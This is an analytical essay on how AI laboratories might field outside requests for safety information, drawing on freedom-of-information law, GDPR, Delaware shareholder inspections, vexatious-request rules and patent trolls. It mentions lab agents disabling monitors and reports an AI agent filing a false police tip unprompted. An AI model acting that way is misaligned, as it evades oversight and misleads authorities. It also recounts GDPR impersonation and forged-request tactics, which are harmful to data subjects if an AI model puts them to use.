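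Publishing without waiting for requests doesn't suit every kind of record. The FDA issues 10,000 to 12,000 inspection forms a year, and people request only about 25% to 35% of them. In 2013 the agency released 93% of the requested forms in full, but it had to read each of those to find the ones containing confidential information. Publishing every form would mean reading thousands more that nobody has requested.

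The number of times a laboratory's agents have disabled a monitor is a good candidate for publication because it needs little review. The transcripts of those incidents are more like the FDA's forms, because someone would have to check each one for secrets and for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Publishing the transcripts would also give competitors material they might never have thought to request.

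### Impersonated requests

If publishing an answer is too risky, one alternative is to check who is asking. Organisations already have to do this under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can face a large fine if it mishandles the request.

James Pavur, a doctoral student at Oxford, tested organisations' identity checks by trying to steal the data of his fiancée, Casey Knerr, with her consent. He sent requests in her name to about 150 organisations from a fake email account (Pavur and Knerr, 2019, *GDPArrrrr*). He began with only her name, phone numbers and email addresses, all of which a stranger could have found or guessed, and he did not forge identity documents or signatures. In the letter, he asked for a wide range of data, hinted that she knew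 about a security breach, and offered to prove her identity only through a secure website, which many smaller organisations did not have.

According to Axios' *Hacking the vulnerabilities in privacy laws* (2019), 83 of the organisations held data about Knerr. About a quarter of those sent sensitive information without any identity check. Another 15% asked for proof that Pavur could easily have forged or stolen, such as a signed statement. About 40% asked for proof he could not get, and 3% misread the letter and deleted the account.

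An education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number. A security firm supplied passwords exposed in earlier breaches. Some of the passwords still worked, including one for a bank account. Pavur sent the letters in two waves and used what he learned from the first to make the second more convincing.

He also persuaded some organisations to relax their rules. A British rail company first asked for a copy of a passport but then accepted a postmarked envelope. A large gaming company asked him to log in, then sent the data anyway when he said he had forgotten the password.

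The percentages are rough because the experiment had only one target, whom the attacker knew, and Pavur did not choose the organisations systematically. He also used a deliberately weak attack, and a criminal willing to forge a passport would probably have done better. The largest companies tended to perform well, while non-profits and medium-sized organisations accounted for about 70% of the mishandled requests, perhaps because they were big enough to worry about the law but had no staff who specialised in it. Even if a laboratory with a few thousand employees has a capable security team, the person who answers its public inbox may not be on that team.

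The best defence in the experiment was to require a login or an email from the address already on the customer's account. A laboratory cannot use this with a stranger who asks about its monitoring. Even perfect identification would help the laboratory less. Knerr was entitled to her data because of who she was, but knowing a stranger's name does not reveal what they will do with an answer.

### Forged requests from officials

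In an emergency data request, police ask a company for a customer's details immediately because someone is in danger, and the company skips some of its usual checks to save time. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns American companies that criminals have been exploiting this by sending fake requests from hacked government email accounts.

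One criminal claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Another offered, for $100, to teach people how to make forged requests. Some of these requests said that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied at once. PayPal refused a forged request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number. The FBI does not estimate how many of these requests succeed.

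Specialist screening helps, but it gives criminals another target. Krebs on Security (2024) found sellers who claimed to offer accounts on Kodex, a startup that helps technology companies detect fake police requests. If the claims are true, a buyer could send a forged request through the system meant to stop it.

AI laboratories should expect the same trick. Many of the companies that the European Commission has questioned since August had presumably never seen a genuine request before. An attacker could forge a follow-up and ask exactly how a company protects its model weights, and the recipient would know that ignoring a real letter could lead to a very large fine.

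The FBI advises companies to check that the laws cited in a request match the country it comes from, to look for doctored signatures, and to contact the sending authority if they have doubts. A laboratory could make the last step routine by calling the regulator on a number it found itself. The call might take an hour, a minor delay when the regulator has allowed weeks for a reply. A genuine official has little reason to object.

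### Delaware's test of purpose

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders inspect some of a company's internal records if they say who they are and why they are asking. Under section 220 of its corporation law, the shareholder must send a written demand under oath, with proof of owning shares, and must have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Valuing the shares and investigating possible mismanagement both count. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

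A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. In *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006), a shareholder wanted records about executive pay but admitted he had no factual support for his claim of mismanagement, and the Delaware Supreme Court rejected his demand. The court described the credible-basis standard as the lowest possible burden of proof but still required some evidence. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020), the same court held that shareholders do not have to show they could win a lawsuit over the suspected wrongdoing.

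A requester with a proper purpose can also have other motives. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had accused the man behind one of its early investors, KT4 Partners, of stealing its trade secrets. KT4 still won the right to investigate how Palantir had changed an agreement with its investors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that KT4 could also see relevant emails, because Palantir had done important business by email.

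In March 2025 Delaware made the test stricter. A shareholder must now describe the purpose of a demand and the records sought with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The law now lists the documents that shareholders can normally see, mostly formal ones such as board minutes, materials given to directors and annual financial statements. To get anything else, a shareholder usually has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. The company can also place reasonable limits on how the shareholder uses and shares the records.

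These changes make it harder to search a company's records speculatively for lawsuit material, but they also protect a company whose most revealing records are informal. If engineers at a laboratory discussed a failed alarm in chat messages and nobody told the board, a shareholder would have to prove that those messages were essential without having seen them. The credible-basis rule creates a similar difficulty at an earlier stage. It works well for a critic who has a leaked memo or a news report, but people often ask safety questions because there is no public evidence either way.

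### Europe's vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To meet the Act's purpose test, the research must help people understand systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children, or assess what the company is doing about them.

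Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides whether they qualify and sends the request to the company. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

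This arrangement takes most of the vetting away from the company that the research might embarrass. It became usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

Events around that date showed the risk of letting companies run the process themselves. A separate part of Article 40 lets researchers apply directly to a company for data that is already public on its platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If companies obstruct access even to public data, a laboratory probably should not be the only judge of who sees its confidential safety records.

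### A rival behind a front

A rival can hide its identity by having someone else make the request. California's rule that laboratories must let a "natural person" contact them doesn't exclude companies, because an employee can make contact by email. FOIA requesters can hire a specialist such as FOI Services, which files under its own name and promises its clients confidentiality. On one page of the FDA's logs that Gargano and colleagues reproduce, five of the 14 requests came from that firm. Law firms also make requests on behalf of others. In *Private Information Acquisition via Freedom of Information Act Requests*, Glaeser, Schonberger and colleagues (2023) found law and intellectual-property firms among the organisations sending requests to the SEC, and linked requests to patent litigation.

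Delaware's courts can sometimes discover that a requester is acting for someone else. In *Simeone v. Walt Disney* (2023), a shareholder demanded records about Disney's opposition to a Florida law restricting classroom discussion of sexual orientation. The evidence showed that lawyers had approached him about bringing the case. The judge rejected the demand, partly because he found that its purposes were the lawyers' and not the shareholder's. But finding this out took sworn testimony and a trial, which is far too much effort for a laboratory that receives hundreds of questions. A rival could also buy a few shares and find a purpose that really does relate to owning them.

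Europe's researcher rules would exclude most consultants because they require independence from commercial interests. A rival could still fund a university project. The applicant would have to disclose that funding, and a regulator could ask about it, but an undeclared consulting contract would be much harder to find. (A later section discusses similar disclosure rules that courts have tried for whoever is behind a patent claim.) The duty to publish limits the damage somewhat, since the rival's competitors can read the results too, but a researcher could still privately pass on what they learned during the project.

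### A critic who cannot give a name

An honest critic may have better reasons than a rival to stay anonymous. An academic might depend on the laboratory for free access to its models, and an engineer at one of its suppliers could lose their job. Either might have a question the laboratory ought to answer.

Delaware would require both requesters to own shares and to swear to a demand in their own names. The engineer and most journalists could not become vetted researchers, because they do not belong to research organisations. FOIA is less strict. The SEC requires a full name and a return address, but the FDA has logged a request under the name "John Doe".

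Anonymity does not reliably indicate innocence either. In *The Information Content of Private Information Acquisition*, Bao, Brendel and colleagues (2025) studied requests to the SEC and found that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were more active after anonymous requests. They examined 22,724 requests from 2006 to 2022, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025). Share prices fell by about 2.4% on average after requests about investigations, and by 3.4% when the requester was anonymous. Some anonymous requesters were apparently well informed about where to look, though the data cannot show whether they were speculators, lawyers or worried insiders.

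Requiring names would affect these requesters very differently. A hedge fund or a rival laboratory can pay a firm to file the request and treat the fee as a business expense. The engineer would have to pay the same fee personally and trust the firm to keep a secret, or say nothing. The rule would therefore tend to silence critics like the engineer without stopping rivals from asking.

How much a requester has to reveal should depend on how sensitive the answer is. If anyone can safely read the answer, the laboratory gains almost nothing from knowing who asked and should accept the question anonymously. If the answer has to stay confidential, the laboratory needs to know who will read it and whom they work for. Even then, a regulator or another trusted body could put the question to the laboratory without passing on the requester's name.

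## Handling vexatious and machine-generated requests

Knowing who sent a question does not reduce the work of answering it. In 2024 a British university estimated that one freedom-of-information request would take its staff more than 100 hours, according to a tribunal judgment on Open Court Data. Anyone could write such a request in a few minutes without knowing how the university stores its records.

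AI widens this gap because it makes requests quicker to write and send. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes the effect on Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people. Its clerk used to hear from the data company SmartProcure about once a year. SmartProcure began writing every quarter, and then other companies started writing at least monthly. Such companies collect public records and sell the results to businesses that want government customers.

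SmartProcure and a startup called Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year. NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate, it would take less than six months to send 1.7 million requests, the record number the federal government received last year. Companies like these can take up a town clerk's whole week without any ill will toward the clerk.

### Britain's cost limit

Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The *Freedom of Information and Data Protection (Appropriate Limit and Fees) Regulations 2004* set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for other authorities, and value staff time at £25 an hour. A government department therefore has to spend up to 24 hours on a request, and a council or university up to 18.

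The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which supervises the Act, explains which hours count toward the cost limit in *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)*. Staff may count the time they need to check whether they hold the information, find it, retrieve it and extract it from documents, but not the time they spend deciding what to withhold or blacking it out.

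If someone asked how often AI agents have disabled a monitoring system and nobody had kept a count, an official would have to open every incident file, at about three minutes each.

| Files to open | Time | Cost at £25 an hour | Government department (£600 limit) | Council or university (£450 limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 hours | £750 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 400 | 20 hours | £500 | Must answer | May refuse |
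| 300 | 15 hours | £375 | Must answer | Must answer |

Here, "must answer" means "must answer unless another exemption applies". An authority that refuses because of cost usually has to help the requester narrow the question, for example by suggesting a shorter period.

The cost estimate has to be realistic. In a 2021 case, someone requested figures on immigration applications by victims of trafficking. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said it would have to run a database query four times and counted an hour for each run. The tribunal allowed only 30 minutes per run because the computer did most of the work, which cut this part of the estimate from £100 to £50. It also refused to count time spent tidying the results into spreadsheets. The Home Office lost because its original estimate had only just exceeded the limit, and these reductions brought it below.

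The regulations also let an authority add up the costs of requests that are for the same or similar information, arrive within 60 working days, and come from one person or from people who appear to be acting together. If a harasser sends forty versions of the same question and each takes an hour, none comes near the limit alone, but together they take 40 hours and cost £1,000. A harasser can avoid this rule by waiting three months between batches or by changing the subject each time.

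A laboratory could copy most of this, but one feature would let it benefit from poor record-keeping. The estimate depends on how an authority actually keeps its records, even if it keeps them badly. In a 2017 case about animal experiments, a university had failed to hold certain licences centrally, as the law required, so they took longer to find. The tribunal let the university count the extra time. Under the same rule, a laboratory that never tallied its monitoring failures could refuse to say how many there had been. A better rule would exclude time lost because the laboratory didn't keep a record it was supposed to keep.

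### The Dransfield test

A request can take little work to answer and still be an abuse. British authorities may refuse vexatious requests, and the leading case on what that means began in 2010, when Alan Dransfield asked Devon County Council for the design drawings of a footbridge at a rugby ground and the results of tests on its lightning protection. The council refused because of his earlier correspondence. According to the ICO's *Does the value and purpose of the request justify its impact*, Dransfield made 11 requests over five years, mostly about lightning protection, and the council accepted that the 2010 request had serious value.

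A first tribunal found the request harmless and ruled for Dransfield. The Upper Tribunal's *Dransfield v Information Commissioner* (2013) reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the reversal in 2015. The Upper Tribunal described a vexatious request as a "manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use of a formal procedure". It suggested considering four things:

- the burden on the authority and its staff
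- the requester's motive
- the value or serious purpose of the request
- any harassment or distress it causes staff

The Court of Appeal said officials should start with a request's value, by asking whether there is any reasonable basis for thinking the information would be useful to the requester or the public. Officials do not score these factors and add them up. A bad motive can count against a request, but the court said even a vengeful person's request has a reasonable foundation if it seeks important information that ought to be public. That would protect a bitter former employee of a laboratory who asks a good question about its safeguards.

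Burden alone can also make a request vexatious. The ICO's *How do we deal with a single burdensome request* cites a ruling that this can happen "regardless of the intentions or bona fides of the requester". Redaction can count as part of that burden, although it does not count towards the cost limit. A laboratory might find 10,000 agent transcripts with one search, then need months to check them for secrets. Under the British rules, the search would cost too little to justify a refusal, but the checking might justify one.

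The test would do little to stop a rival or an attacker, because either could send one short, polite question about how a laboratory monitors its agents. The question would impose little burden and distress nobody, and the answer would have obvious public value.

Authorities seldom use their power to refuse vexatious requests. *A Request Too Far* (Cuillier, Kimball and colleagues, 2025) puts vexatious requests at 3.0% in central government and 0.16% in local government. In the paper's survey of British records officers, the average respondent considered 22% of requests unduly burdensome. These figures come from different sources, but they suggest that officers answer most of the requests they find burdensome, or refuse them on other grounds. The paper also reports that officers find it daunting to accuse someone of being vexatious.

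### Connecticut's independent commission

British authorities decide for themselves whether a request is vexatious, and the requester can then complain. Since October 2018, a Connecticut agency has had to persuade an independent commission before it can treat someone as a vexatious requester, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Appeals Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2018).

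The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *Denial of access to public records or meetings* sets out the procedure. The agency files a petition under oath that describes the number, scope and language of the requests and any pattern of abuse. The commission's executive director can recommend rejecting a weak petition without a hearing, in which case the commissioners vote and explain their reasons in writing. Otherwise both sides get a hearing, and the commission must decide within a year of the petition.

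If the agency wins, the commission can let it ignore the requester's future requests for up to a year. The requester then has 15 days to appeal to a court. The commission can also fine officials up to $5,000 for denying access without reasonable grounds.

Unlike the Dransfield test, Connecticut's list of factors leaves out motive and distress. It covers what the requester did, which is easier to prove. But Connecticut's remedy is harsher in one respect, because an agency that obtains an order against a requester can ignore that person's new and important questions along with the vexatious ones.

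The procedure is slow and rarely used. Cuillier and colleagues report that by September 2025 agencies had filed a few dozen petitions, and the commission's staff had pursued only a few. In *Matthew Olson v. Freedom of Information Commission* (2024), a requester argued in Connecticut Superior Court that the law was too vague and discriminated against his views. The judge upheld the commission's decision on a record of more than 1,400 pages.

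An agency can spend more on fighting a requester than on answering the request. Revello (2026) reports in *Thomaston spent $150K fighting FOIAs from single resident, and keeps losing* that the town of Thomaston spent nearly $150,000 on legal fees over one resident's requests and complaints, and kept losing.

A 2026 bill would toughen the law by letting agencies ignore a repeat offender for up to three years and letting the commission consider threats or harassment unconnected to any request. Supporters pointed to growing numbers of requests, including AI-generated ones, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Talk to the hand* (2026). The commission objected to part of the bill, saying there must be a "nexus" between the person's conduct and their requests, according to Inside Investigator's *Bill proposes expanding vexatious requester law*. Without that requirement, a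 laboratory with a similar rule could ignore a researcher's questions because the researcher had been rude about it on social media. The bill passed a committee, but LegiPlex's *An Act Concerning Vexatious Requesters Under The Freedom Of Information Act* (2026) lists no vote by the full Senate.

### What records officers find hard

The American FOIA has no rule against vexatious requests. To find out how federal agencies cope, the FOIA Advisory Committee surveyed records officers between January and March 2026 and published the results in its *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). Of the 211 people who responded, 193 were eligible. They volunteered through a professional association and agency contacts, so the results may not represent all federal records officers.

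Two-thirds of respondents (67%) were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests, and only 7% were not concerned at all. They most often described requests as vexatious or unduly burdensome when they were broad and vague and sought a lot of records. They less often cited bad faith, duplicates and organised campaigns, and one officer had received a request that consisted only of the word "hello".

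A well-meaning person can easily write a broad, vague request, especially without knowing how an agency files its records. The officers preferred to handle such requests by talking to the requester. JD Supra's *Denial of Request for 44,536 Emails as Unduly Burdensome Violated FOIA* describes a case in which a narrower search reduced 44,536 emails to 1,783. The public body still refused, and an outside reviewer ruled against the body.

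Respondents also suggested better software, clearer law, higher fees, more staff, and training for requesters. A smaller number wanted to ban or charge people who abuse the system. The subcommittee's only formal recommendation was that agencies regularly check whether they have enough staff and technology.

Staffing may matter more than any change in the requests. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff, which more than doubles the work for each remaining person even if the number of requests stays the same. Another respondent said their agency had received no requests since February 2025 because layoffs had eliminated the intake team.

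Cuillier and colleagues found that the burden is also uneven. Among local election officials in the United States, 72% strongly agreed that a few requests took up a disproportionate amount of time. An earlier presentation, also called *A Request Too Far*, gives the sample as 659 officials in 2024. In the British survey, 79% of records officers agreed with a similar statement. If a few requests cause most of the burden, a laboratory can handle those individually without restricting other requesters.

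### Requests written by AI

Officials disagree about how many requests AI now writes, partly because they have to guess. In the US survey, 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they had not, and half did not know. Of those who had, 58% thought AI generated no more than a tenth of the requests they received. When Cuillier and colleagues asked British officers, 26 said they had received AI-generated requests, 31 said they had not, and 17 were unsure.

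Officers look for identical wording, invented legal citations and many requests arriving within seconds. None of these signs is conclusive. The FOIA Advisory Committee notes that people have used letter generators and automated scripts for years.

David Cuillier estimated that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026. Newsroom America reports that the figure was close to zero before 2025. Cuillier sat on the subcommittee that ran the federal survey, so his estimate and the survey are not entirely independent. Even if none of the AI-written requests would have existed without AI, a 29% share would mean that AI increased the number of requests by about 41%, which is a smaller strain than losing half the staff.

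The ICO, Britain's information regulator, has told authorities not to treat AI use as an abuse. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) requires them to answer an AI-written request that meets the ordinary requirements of the Freedom of Information Act, even if it cites cases that do not exist. Staff may ask what the requester wants and politely point out that the AI has made a mistake. They can still refuse repeated requests for similar information, requests intended only to disrupt their work, and high-volume campaigns.

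The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) already applies to AI laboratories and covers the kind of personal-data request that Pavur faked. A company must treat an AI-assisted request like any other. If it suspects that somebody has used AI to forge an identity document, it should check with the person whose data was requested.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest survey of the problem. It defines agentic flooding as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan used a language model to search for possible cases in 12 countries, then checked its work by hand. A case counted if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable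 source attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions.

Schmitz and colleagues found that requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases they studied and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, people used AI to write text with little effort, then generally submitted it themselves. The study found no clear evidence of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

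The study cannot show how common flooding is or that AI caused it. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed, and only 25 cases have figures for volume over time. An overworked office also has a reason to blame AI, because doing so can help it argue for more money. Chautauqua County in New York may be right that AI is overloading it with records requests, but it made that claim while asking for another paralegal, at a cost of $105,982, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026).

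### The false police tip

In July 2026, an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website without being asked to, Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

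The Dransfield test fits this filer badly because an agent has no human motive to examine and one tip imposes hardly any burden. The tip would fail on value because it was false, but somebody has to investigate a plausible tip to find that out. Threatening the filer with a ban or a fine would not have helped unless the threat reached the company running the agent.

An AI agent could send California's portal for AI safety incidents a convincing account of something that never happened, and if officials chose to read it, a real laboratory might have to respond to the false claim. Asking every filer for details that staff can check, such as a log or the time of the event, would help them spot false reports, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

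### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | A determined abuser | An ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Structured form | Can have AI fill it in, but staff can sort the entries faster | Gets help with what to include, but may find no box for an unexpected problem |
| Length limit | Cannot send 4,000 pages, but can split them into many requests | Rarely notices, unless the evidence is long |
| Merging duplicates | Gains little from forty versions of one question, but can ask forty different ones | Gets the shared answer, unless staff merge a question that was really different |
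| Proof of personhood | Cannot leave a simple bot running, but can submit AI text by hand | Has an extra step, which some people will fail |
| Cap on requests | Needs more names or more employees | Rarely reaches it, unless investigating something in depth |
| Fee | Pays, if the answer is worth more than the fee | May give up, especially if poor |
| Publishing answers in advance | Can still demand more | Gets the answer without asking |

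Proof of personhood has become popular because it seems to address AI-generated requests directly. WestCOG (2026), a council of local governments in Connecticut, proposes letting towns pause a request until the sender proves they are human, without having to give a name. This would protect anonymous critics, and it might have stopped the Philadelphia tip. But it would do little about most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, in which a person made the submission. They also note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to exclude bots, no longer identify humans reliably.

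A cap works better if it limits hours of work instead of the number of requests. Six bills in Illinois concern people who file dozens of requests a year, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Illinois all about tackling vexatious requests* (2026). Someone who files that many may be harassing the recipient, or may be a journalist asking many small, precise questions. Britain's cost limit seems right to treat one 30-hour question as more of a problem than ten one-hour questions.

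The effect of a fee depends heavily on how an agency charges it. A fee of $1 per request would cost NationGraph $10,000 a day at its claimed rate, but a resident making one request would pay only $1. A charge for staff time would fall hardest on anyone with one difficult question. British authorities can generally charge only for things like copying and postage, not for staff time.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely on fees, caps and similar barriers because they are quick to introduce. Governments had already added some barrier in 17% of the cases. These measures have worked before, but they tend to deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. They also do little about requests that are merely long.

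Cuillier and colleagues prefer that public bodies publish records in advance, talk to requesters early and pay for better technology. Their draft list of less favourable approaches includes caps, vague powers to refuse, and bans on anonymity or AI. This preference is unsurprising, since Cuillier directs a project that campaigns for access to records, but officials who handle requests partly share it. In the British survey, 87% supported publishing more in advance, compared with 74% who wanted a stronger power to refuse vexatious requests and 61% who wanted fees.

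A laboratory can also use AI tools, which a town clerk may not have, to group duplicate requests, find earlier answers and draft replies, leaving staff to decide what to release. In a quarter of the flooding cases, governments had introduced AI tools in response. Frontier developers sell software that reads and sorts documents, so they would have trouble arguing that they cannot sort the requests they receive.

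### Calling a critic vexatious

The strongest reason to distrust a power to refuse vexatious requests is that officials can use it against people who embarrass them. Eddington (2026) says in *The FBI's FOIA Blacklist* that the FBI has marked some FOIA requesters as "vexsome". He cites internal records obtained by John Greenewald, who runs an archive of government documents. One of the labelled requesters was the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Eddington works.

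Eddington asked the FBI for records explaining how it defines and uses the label. The FBI replied that it could find none, and Cato sued. Eddington argues that FOIA gives agencies no authority to keep such a list, and that journalists and watchdogs often need to file dozens or even hundreds of requests.

This is one side's account of an ongoing lawsuit. It shows that the FBI used the label, but not that the FBI delayed or refused any request because of it. Even so, an unexplained label is worrying because the people given it cannot find out what it does or challenge it.

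In a smaller example from the federal survey, one officer complained about "nuisance requesters" linked to the Heritage Foundation or other "right leaning" organisations. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that the Heritage Foundation did file thousands of requests in 2024, sometimes several a minute. But the officer described the requesters by their politics as well as by what they had sent. A laboratory's staff could just as easily come to see a campaign group as a nuisance, and they would have more at stake personally than a civil servant does.

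### Reviewing a refusal

One protection is to judge the request, not the person. In a 2026 judgment published by Open Court Data, a British tribunal said that the focus belongs on the request and that the threshold for refusal is high. The tribunals and courts stretched this principle in Dransfield's case by accepting that his history could make a new request vexatious, even though the council conceded that the request had serious value. A safer rule for a laboratory would let a person's history justify merging or delaying their requests, but would require an answer to any new question that matters to safety.

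Written reasons help because others can check them. The Home Office lost its case because the tribunal could see how many minutes it had allowed for each task. British authorities must tell a requester that they are relying on the cost limit, but the ICO's *Estimates or refusals* treats explaining the calculation as good practice, not a legal duty. A laboratory should have to show its calculation, because an outsider knows much less about its records than about a council's.

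The last protection is an independent appeal. In Britain a requester can complain to the ICO and then appeal to a tribunal, whose decisions judges sometimes correct. In *Steven Edward Burton v Information Commissioner* (2024), the Upper Tribunal said the lower tribunal had been wrong to throw out a requester's appeal without properly considering his argument that the cost of answering was a "drop in the ocean" for the authority.

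A regulator may eventually stop deciding a requester's complaints. In March 2018 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told Dransfield that it would stop deciding his unless circumstances changed significantly. The next year it closed a new complaint, about a council's spending on a lawsuit, with a short email that referred to the old letter. The Upper Tribunal's *Dransfield -v- Information Commissioner* (2020) held that he could not appeal, because the law allows appeals only against the ICO's decisions and it had declined to make one. The judge described years of abusive emails, which gave the ICO reason to be frustrated, but it was now judging Dransfield himself rather than his requests.

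A laboratory that answers questions voluntarily starts with fewer protections for requesters than any of these systems. Nobody can overrule it when it calls a question vexatious, unless it agrees in advance to let an outside body review its refusals. It could also publish how many questions it refuses and on what grounds.

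## Making bad-faith filing costly

A harasser who sends a laboratory forty questions can rarely get it to pay them to stop, because the laboratory can ignore the questions. A patent owner has more leverage. Patent assertion entities (PAEs) buy patents and make money by demanding payment from companies they accuse of using the inventions. Critics call the worst of them patent trolls. A PAE sells no products, so the companies it sues cannot countersue it for infringement. It also has few documents to hand over in discovery, while a defendant may have to search years of engineering and sales records.

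The first threat costs almost nothing to send. *Closing in on the Patent Troll* (Roberts, 2025) describes how a company, Landmark Technology A, wrote to almost 1,200 small businesses from January 2019, demanding $65,000 from each for a licence. If only one business in a hundred had paid, Landmark would have collected about $780,000. Several businesses in Washington State settled quickly, even though the patent was probably invalid.

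### Why a company pays a claim it could defeat

Suppose a patent assertion entity (PAE) sues for $1 million and has a 10% chance of winning. The defendant's lawyers charge $300,000 through the end of discovery, and for simplicity the case costs nothing after that. Fighting costs the defendant $400,000 on average: $300,000 in fees plus a 10% chance of losing $1 million. If the PAE offers a licence for $200,000, the defendant saves $200,000 on average by paying. It would save $100,000 even if it were certain to win.

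The PAE does well too. Its claim is worth $100,000 on average, and it gets twice that without having to prove anything.

A company that expects more claims might decide differently. Paying three PAEs would cost $600,000, so fighting the first for $400,000 is cheaper if it deters the other two. A large company can afford to build a reputation for fighting, but a bakery with a website probably can't.

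Many real settlements fit this pattern. For *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, used its legal powers to obtain confidential records from 22 patent assertion entities (PAEs) covering 2009 to 2014. It found two kinds of business. Litigation PAEs usually sued first and settled soon afterwards, while Portfolio PAEs negotiated licences to hundreds or thousands of patents at a time.

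| | Litigation PAEs | Portfolio PAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lawsuits | 96% | 4% |
| Share of licences | 91% | 9% |
| Revenue | About $800 million | About $3.2 billion |
| Licences that followed a lawsuit | 93% | 29% |
| Size of licences | 77% under $300,000 | 65% over $1 million |

The FTC compared the $300,000 figure with a survey of patent lawyers, which estimated that defending such a suit through the end of discovery cost between $300,000 and $2.5 million. It concluded that the small settlements were consistent with nuisance litigation. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations* objects that the benchmark comes from a single survey and that the FTC ignored legitimate reasons to settle. The objection is fair, since $100,000 might also be a reasonable price for a minor invention.

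### Which companies PAEs sue

Most patent cases settle too early for anyone to learn whether the defendant infringed. In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) looked instead at which publicly traded companies were targeted, using data on 21,300 legal actions from 2005 to 2015. They studied non-practising entities, a slightly broader category than patent assertion entities (PAEs) because it includes small inventors.

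These entities were about twice as likely to sue a company with one standard deviation more cash. Cash from a business unrelated to the patent predicted lawsuits almost as well as cash from the accused business. If the entities were mainly policing infringement, a target's spare cash should not matter much. They were also more likely to sue companies with small legal teams, and about 19% more likely to sue companies already busy with other lawsuits. After losing or settling, companies cut their research and development spending by about 20% compared with similar companies.

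The defendant's cash was not a significant factor when small inventors sued, or when companies that make products sued each other. A rule that punished everyone who sues without making a product would therefore penalize small inventors for a tactic they don't use.

### Asking for particulars

Vermont passed the first state law against bad-faith patent infringement claims in 2013. The Vermont General Assembly's *Bad Faith Assertions of Patent Infringement* lists evidence of bad faith that a court may consider, including a demand letter that omits the patent number, the owner's name and address, or facts about how the target's product infringes. Other evidence includes an unreasonably short deadline, a price unrelated to the value of the licence, and a failure to compare the patent with the product before writing. Supplying missing details on request counts in the sender's favour, as does being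 the original inventor or a university.

This adds very little work for an honest sender, who already knows the details of the infringement. Someone writing to 1,200 businesses would have to make 1,200 comparisons, which would take 2,400 hours at two hours each. The burden has probably shrunk since 2013, though, because an AI model can now draft a plausible comparison in minutes.

A laboratory could ask for similar details in a safety complaint, such as which model was involved, what it did and when. It should ask for fewer details from someone who only has a question, because a researcher who wants to know whether anyone reviews a monitor's alerts cannot describe a failure that only the laboratory can see.

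Reforming patent demand letters may not change much if the real threat is a lawsuit. The FTC found no patent assertion entity (PAE) in its study that earned small licence fees from letters alone, and it warned that reforming letters would not fully solve the problem. But *Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions* (Dayani, 2023) describes a PAE, MPHJ, that wrote to more than 16,000 small firms in 2012 and 2013 and never sued any of them, presumably expecting some to pay.

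### Fee awards and bonds

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. Patent law lets a judge make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in "exceptional" cases, but until 2014 a defendant usually had to prove that the claim was both baseless and brought in bad faith. The Supreme Court relaxed this test in Octane Fitness. A case can now qualify if it stands out because one side's position was especially weak or that side litigated unreasonably, and the winner only has to meet the ordinary civil standard of proof.

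In the earlier example, the defendant has a 90% chance of winning. If judges always awarded a winning defendant its $300,000 in fees, fighting would cost $130,000 on average, and the defendant should refuse the $200,000 licence. If judges awarded fees after only half of wins, fighting would cost $265,000 on average, and the defendant should still pay for the licence. Fighting costs less than the licence only when the chance of a fee award after a win is above about 74%.

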